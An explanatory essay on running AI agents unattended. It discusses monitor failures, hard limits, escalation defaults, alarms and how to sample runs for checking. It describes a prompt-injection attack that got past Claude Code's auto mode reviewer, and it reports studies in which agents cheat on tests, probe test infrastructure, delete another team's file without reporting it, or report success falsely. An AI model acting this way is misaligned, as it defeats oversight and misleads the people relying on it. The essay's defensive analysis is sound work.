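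*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites evidence that language models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. In its example, three strong models read the same email before an agent pays an invoice. A good forgery can fool all three, in which case their approvals provide no more protection than one model's would.

A model from another company might avoid some of the first model's errors, but it would still read the same forged email. A better second check would use other evidence, such as the bank account that received the last payment to that supplier. Caper follows the same principle by examining what a command did as well as its text.

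### Willison's case for hard limits

When auto mode appeared in March, Willison objected that protection against prompt injection shouldn't depend on AI, because its answers aren't fully predictable. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. In August, he agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He described a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a setup command that looks routine but steals data, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

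Later that month, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that he reported worked 80% of the time. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how the attack led Claude Code to unpack an archive and then run code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command.

According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a best-effort convenience feature and that a series of individually harmless steps can get past it. The company considers operating-system isolation combined with control of network traffic to be the real security boundary.

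Rehberger's success is consistent with the 720 failed attacks, because Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of scenarios refined against an older model, while he looked for a weakness in the current product. An attacker can do the same, trying many approaches on their own copy and using only one that works. The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a determined attacker. It is more useful for estimating the danger from accidents, because an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't searching for a way past the reviewer.

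Hard limits also have drawbacks. They require extra configuration, and Anthropic points out that giving an agent network access weakens a sandbox's isolation. A fixed rule also allows any action within its limits, including a wrong one. For example, an agent allowed to cancel jobs on a cluster could cancel job-dev-4812-s instead of job-dev-4812-a, even if they belong to different users. Preventing that requires separate permissions for each user's jobs or a reviewer that can check who owns them.

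But a hard limit restricts the damage even when both the agent and the reviewer are wrong. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that everyone believed could only manage web domains. If that had been true, Railway would have rejected the deletion without anyone having to judge whether the command was dangerous.

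## What has to be settled before nobody is watching?

A hard limit works without supervision, but someone has to set it before the agent starts. The same goes for every other decision a person would make during a supervised run. The user has to decide which actions and credentials the agent may use, how much time and money it may spend, and what counts as permission. They also need to work out what happens if the agent's question goes unanswered, where the agent can safely stop, who gets an alarm, and how someone will check the results.

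### Trains without staff and engine rooms without a watch

Railways and shipping have turned many of these decisions into rules. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines grades of automation for urban railways. Grade 3 trains still carry an attendant, but trains at Grade 4, the highest, run with no staff on board. Equipment therefore has to keep the train clear of people and obstacles, work the doors and detect emergencies. The IEC's safety standard for such railways, IEC 62267, lists hazards and possible safeguards, such as platform doors. The operator chooses among the safeguards after analysing the risks of the particular line.

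SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, has rules for "periodically unattended machinery spaces", which are engine rooms that the crew leave for part of the day, usually at night. A ship with such an engine room must be as safe as one with engineers present, and passenger ships need special consideration from the country that registers them.

| | Grade of Automation 4 railway | Periodically unattended engine room |
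|---|---|---|
| Who is absent | All staff on the train | The engineers, for part of the day |
| Who stays on duty | Staff in a control centre | A duty engineer on call and an officer on the bridge |
| What raises an alarm | Passengers' emergency calls, fire or smoke, and equipment faults | Fire, rising water in the bilges, and machinery faults |
| What happens automatically | The train brakes if it goes too fast or reaches the end of its cleared track | The part in immediate danger shuts down, and a standby generator starts if the main one fails |

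In both industries, someone is still on duty elsewhere when a train or engine room is "unattended". The international watchkeeping rules require the duty engineer to be immediately available to go to the engine room. The IEC standards don't set the number of control-centre staff, which depends on the line and its safety analysis. An agent that runs overnight while its whole team sleeps has less human support than the train or the ship.

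### Actions and credentials

A list of forbidden actions is much stronger if something other than the agent enforces it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. An explicit list of prohibited behaviour, with a threat of automatic failure, cut this to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Cutting off internet access would have stopped the searches however the model interpreted its instructions.

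The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends enforcing limits on agents at a gateway that every action must pass through. Under its three tiers, low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement, medium-risk actions run and notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. An operator who is asleep can't act on a notification until morning, so before an overnight run someone has to decide whether each medium-risk action may run without anyone knowing or should wait.

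*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices at very low temperatures, where a wrong setting could damage the device or the equipment. The operator first runs code that loads the device's safety limits into the software controlling the instruments. The software then raises an error for any setting outside those limits, before any hardware moves.

Before HERA can work alone, the operator must grant autonomy with a phrase given in the written brief, and the equipment must pass a checklist. HERA reads the state of the equipment, without changing anything, and checks, for example, that the magnet is at zero field and that the loaded limits match the device's data sheet. If any item fails, HERA stays in a supervised mode in which the operator runs each measurement. The brief also lists operations that need the operator's consent and operations that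 HERA may never perform.

HERA isn't allowed to change its safety limits, but it has command-line access to the computer that controls the equipment. A laboratory that wanted a firmer guarantee could keep the limits in hardware or on a machine the agent can't reach.

GenericAgent, a general-purpose agent that works on its user's computer, has gone further in choosing its own work. One overnight session began automatically, without an assigned task, after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. A preset policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, but ruled out payments, publishing anything online and destructive changes to the system. Over 15 or more rounds, the agent listed open network ports, wrote three monitoring scripts, found two known vulnerabilities in an installed software package and corrected file names in its own records.

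At 3 a.m., an agent found a stock-trading program that was using 939 network ports and about 500 MB of memory. Closing a program is normally easy to undo, but not if the program was about to place an order. Whether an action is reversible can depend on facts the agent doesn't have, so listing the specific actions it may take is safer than giving it general permission to do "reversible" work.

GenericAgent's developers chose this session from a pool of more than 500 as a demonstration. It shows that limited overnight work is possible, but not how often the agent stays within its limits. The agent wrote the monitoring scripts with a tool that runs any Python or shell code, so the same tool could also delete a folder. A restricted user account would prevent that even if the agent misunderstood the policy. The agent also read technology websites that night, and an attacker could have hidden instructions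 there, which is another reason not to rely on the agent to follow the policy.

### Money and time

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. Suppose a customer-service agent may refund up to $50 per order without approval, and it misreads a delivery notice that affects 2,000 orders. It could refund $100,000 by morning. A nightly cap of $500 would stop it after ten refunds of $50. For purchases, AP2's signed payment mandates can set such limits, and a company can set others through its bank or payment provider.

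It also helps to limit how many times an agent may retry a failed action. SOLAS requires a limit on consecutive failed attempts by a ship's automatic system to start a propulsion engine, because each attempt uses compressed air and the crew will need some of it to start the engine themselves. Similarly, an agent that keeps retrying a failed login can lock the account that staff need in the morning, or spend the month's budget for an outside service.

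Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model doing highly autonomous work should agree with the user on a scope that covers the goals it may pursue, acceptable side effects and the resources it may use. The scope should also include a shutdown timer, which ends the work at a set time or condition unless a person renews it. Scheduled jobs, by contrast, commonly keep running until someone cancels them.

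The agent's time limit should fall before its results take effect and shortly before a person becomes available. If new prices go live at 8 a.m. and the first employee arrives at 7:30, the limit could be 7. The agent should start wrapping up earlier, because an abrupt cut-off might leave only half of the prices changed.

### What counts as permission

During a long run, an agent can come across many things that look like approval. A comment in a file might say that a manager has agreed to a deletion, or a second agent might pass on a message that the customer has consented. Under the Model Spec, instructions inside files, web pages and tool results have no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution (2026), which plays a similar role for Claude, says that when an agent relays an approval it can't grant itself, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential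 approvals against other information. At night there may be nothing to check them against, in which case the sensible course is to leave the action undone.

HERA's rule is simpler. Only the operator's phrase counts, and it lapses whenever the agent stops over a safety concern.

Users could also write general rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". Yan's August 2026 experiment, with a simulated assistant and 113 participants, tested whether this protects people. The 35 people in the rule-writing group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who judged every action separately (the plausible range is 8 to 32 points). It was also about 15 points lower than in the group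 with an automated reviewer, but that difference was less certain.

The rules protected people so little because participants mostly used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran automatically. In 56 cases, participants had to decide on an action that they had said before the session the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

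Participants may have wanted to leave the decision for later. In the private-information category, every action in the script went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task. But participants didn't know that when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". In other categories, "never" would also have blocked actions they needed.

In an unattended run, the effect of an "ask" rule depends entirely on what the software does when nobody answers. We can calculate from Yan's counts what would have happened if every prompt had gone unanswered. If the software had refused after a time limit, it would have allowed only 15 of the 245 unwanted actions (6%), but also only 192 of the 385 actions that the task required (50%). If it had proceeded after a time limit, it would have allowed 97% of the required actions and 87% of the unwanted ones.

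Yan's participants supervised one scripted day with nothing real at stake. Some of the rule-writing group joined later without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result. People who knew they would be away might also choose "never" more often. Even a "never" rule works only if the software recognizes which actions it covers. Yan had a language model sort tools into the categories the rules use, and in a simulated test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. For credentials and payments, a limit enforced by the bank or server avoids this problem.

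### When nobody answers

AWS advises sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer after a set time or falling back to a safe default, and it lists open-ended waiting as a mistake. Waiting is often safe if the agent's other work can continue and someone will eventually see the question. It is harder to choose a default for each kind of question before it comes up. An online shop might choose the following defaults.

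| Question at 3 a.m. | Default if nobody answers | Cost of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Is a 40% price rise from a supplier correct? | Keep the old price and update the other products | Some sales at too low a price |
| Which of two customers named Smith placed this order? | Hold the order | A late delivery |
| Can the old product photos go? | Keep them | A little storage |
| The disk will be full by 4 a.m. Which files can go? | Pause uploads and call the duty engineer | Customers can't send photos for returns |

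In the full-disk case, waiting lets the server fail, so the default has to include some action the team has approved beforehand. Here it also needs a person on call.

Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to look for ways to avoid losing time waiting for human input on long autonomous tasks, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also advises Claude to be most careful just before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running, the constitution allows it to bring the work to an orderly close or seek someone's attention before going on.

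This is good advice, but an agent may have trouble telling that nobody is aware of it. A scheduled agent can receive the same input each night whether its owner reads every report or hasn't opened one in a month. The software around the agent could record whether anyone opens the reports, and a company might suspend any schedule after five unread reports. That would also enforce the limit from outside the model. Outside enforcement matters because a developer's document describes how a model should behave, and Kouremetis's models often ignored much plainer instructions.

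### Where the agent can stop

A safe state is one that the system can reach without human help and where waiting does little harm. For a train, this usually means standing still. But if a passenger raises an alarm between stations, many driverless metros continue to the next one, because people can get out more safely at a platform than in a tunnel.

A ship that loses propulsion in a narrow channel may be in more danger than one with a faulty engine. SOLAS therefore allows automatic shutdown of the propulsion system only for faults that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. If the remote control system fails, the propeller should normally keep its speed and direction until the crew take local control. A car's minimal risk condition, however, usually involves stopping, so one general rule wouldn't suit every vehicle.

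The safe state for a software agent also depends on the circumstances. When an agent is moving an online shop to new servers, for example, the safe state changes as the job proceeds.

| Stage | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Copying data | The old servers keep taking orders; the agent leaves the incomplete copy unused |
| Switching orders to the new servers | The agent completes the switch or reverses it, so that all orders go to one place |
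| After the switch | The new servers take orders; the old data stays untouched until someone checks the move |

The team can test this plan on a copy of the shop by cutting the agent off at random moments and then trying to place an order. If the plan relies on the agent to get the shop working again after every interruption, it fails when the agent crashes. A separate program that can complete or reverse the switch would cover that case.

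HERA shows the value of letting an agent stop before it reaches a fixed limit. In its first test on one device, electrical leakage began to rise faster than expected, although the voltage was still within safety limits. HERA stopped, notified the operator, returned to supervised mode and waited 11.4 hours for a decision. The operator judged the leakage acceptable and granted autonomy again. HERA later reached the same conclusion about the device as a human expert, whose answer the researchers had sealed beforehand.

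The stop may have been reasonable even though it turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose a replacement device would take three weeks (504 hours) to make. Counting only lost time, an 11.4-hour wait is worthwhile if continuing has more than about a 2.3% chance (11.4 ÷ 504) of destroying the device. But an agent that stopped this way every night would be of little use, so the operator also needs to record which stops were justified and adjust the brief.

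An agent also has to check whether anything has changed before it resumes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, use the example of an engineering design that changes while an agent's calculation is still running. The calculation may be correct for the old design, but the agent can't file it as evidence about the new one. Similarly, a pricing agent that pauses at 1 a.m. and gets its answer at 8 should look for a newer file from the supplier before it continues.

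### Who gets the alarm

On a ship with an unattended engine room, SOLAS requires an alarm system that reaches people wherever they are likely to be. A fault sounds an alarm in the machinery control room and in the engineers' shared rooms. A selector switch also connects the system to the engineers' cabins, at least one of which must always stay connected. The bridge gets an alarm for anything the officer on watch must act on or know about. If nobody attends to a fault within a limited time, the system sounds the general engineers' alarm.

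The rules also cover failures of the alarm system itself. If it loses its normal power, it switches to a standby supply and signals the loss. Acknowledging one alarm must not block another, and the light for each fault stays on until someone has corrected the fault.

A company could copy most of this for agents. It would name a person on call for each night and a second person to alert if the first doesn't respond within a set time. Someone who silences an alert about a failed backup should still receive one about a deleted table. The company would also have to decide which alerts can wait until morning.

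The agent shouldn't be the only source of alarms, because a crashed agent sends none. A separate monitor can check for a short signal from the agent every few minutes and call someone if the signals stop. It can also watch things the agent may not notice or report, such as the number of records in the customer table. HERA sends its messages through Slack, a workplace chat service, which was enough when the agent had already stopped and could wait. A chat message isn't reliable enough for an urgent problem, such as a disk that will be full in an hour.

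### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

If no alarm sounds, the first thing anyone sees in the morning is probably the agent's own summary. An agent can report success because a tool reported success, even though the result is wrong. In an example by Wang and colleagues, an agent tries to widen the channels in a cooling plate from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program reports that it saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. Only opening the saved design and measuring the channels would reveal the failure.

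An agent may also have taken a shortcut. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

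The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with Faisal's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows how many of 200 runs would involve cheating at each rate.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Expected in 200 runs |
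|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 126 |

These rates measure cheating, which an agent could still admit. They also come from test scenarios, so the rate in a company's own work could be quite different. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to one company's test. An agent that passes a check by cheating produces the evidence of success its user would look for, and the user would have to trust the same agent to disclose the cheating.

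The person who sets the task should decide beforehand what evidence would show that it is done, and get that evidence from somewhere the agent can't change. After a price update, a separate program could compare the live prices with the supplier's file. HERA can add entries to its measurement notebook but can't edit or delete earlier ones, so a reviewer can see what it tried as well as what it concluded.

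A report that the agent found nothing needs particular care. HERA once concluded that a device wasn't a superconductor after searching only part of the available range. The operator pointed out the gap in one message, and HERA found the superconductivity. Gomez and colleagues then added guidance to search the whole accessible range before concluding that something is absent. An agent that reports "no errors in the accounts" should also list which accounts it examined.

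### How many runs to check

Few companies can examine every run closely, so they may check a random sample. If 1% of runs are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all good is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A company therefore needs to check about 300 randomly chosen runs, and find them all good, before it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all runs are bad.

A small sample is also unlikely to find rare failures. Suppose 2 of a company's 200 nightly runs are bad, about what GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate would produce, and a reviewer checks 10 of them. The chance of missing both is

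(190 × 189) ÷ (200 × 199) = 90.2%

so the reviewer finds a bad run only about 10% of the time.

| Runs checked out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one of the two bad runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 59 | 50% |
| 155 | 95% |

All of this assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad run they check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people resolved only 39% of silent defects. A reviewer who spotted bad runs at that rate would have about a 4% chance of finding one in 10 checks. If that reviewer found no bad runs in 300 checks, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.6% of runs were bad.

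The arithmetic for a clean sample also assumes that bad runs occur independently, but agents that share instructions or records may fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% still cheated.

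Suppose 30 agents share a record each night and, in the extreme case, either all cheat or none do. Ten clean nights give 300 clean runs but only ten independent observations. The company could be 95% confident only that the agents cheat on fewer than about 26% of nights (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). It would learn more by checking one run on each of 300 nights than by checking 30 runs on each of ten.

Even that evidence goes out of date when the model, the instructions or a supplier's file format changes. After such a change, the company should check more runs and put some of the old limits back until it has fresh results.

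Random checks work best alongside simple tests of every run, such as whether the number of orders has dropped or a payment has gone to a new account. These tests can hold back a suspicious result before anyone uses it, which a review the next morning can't do.
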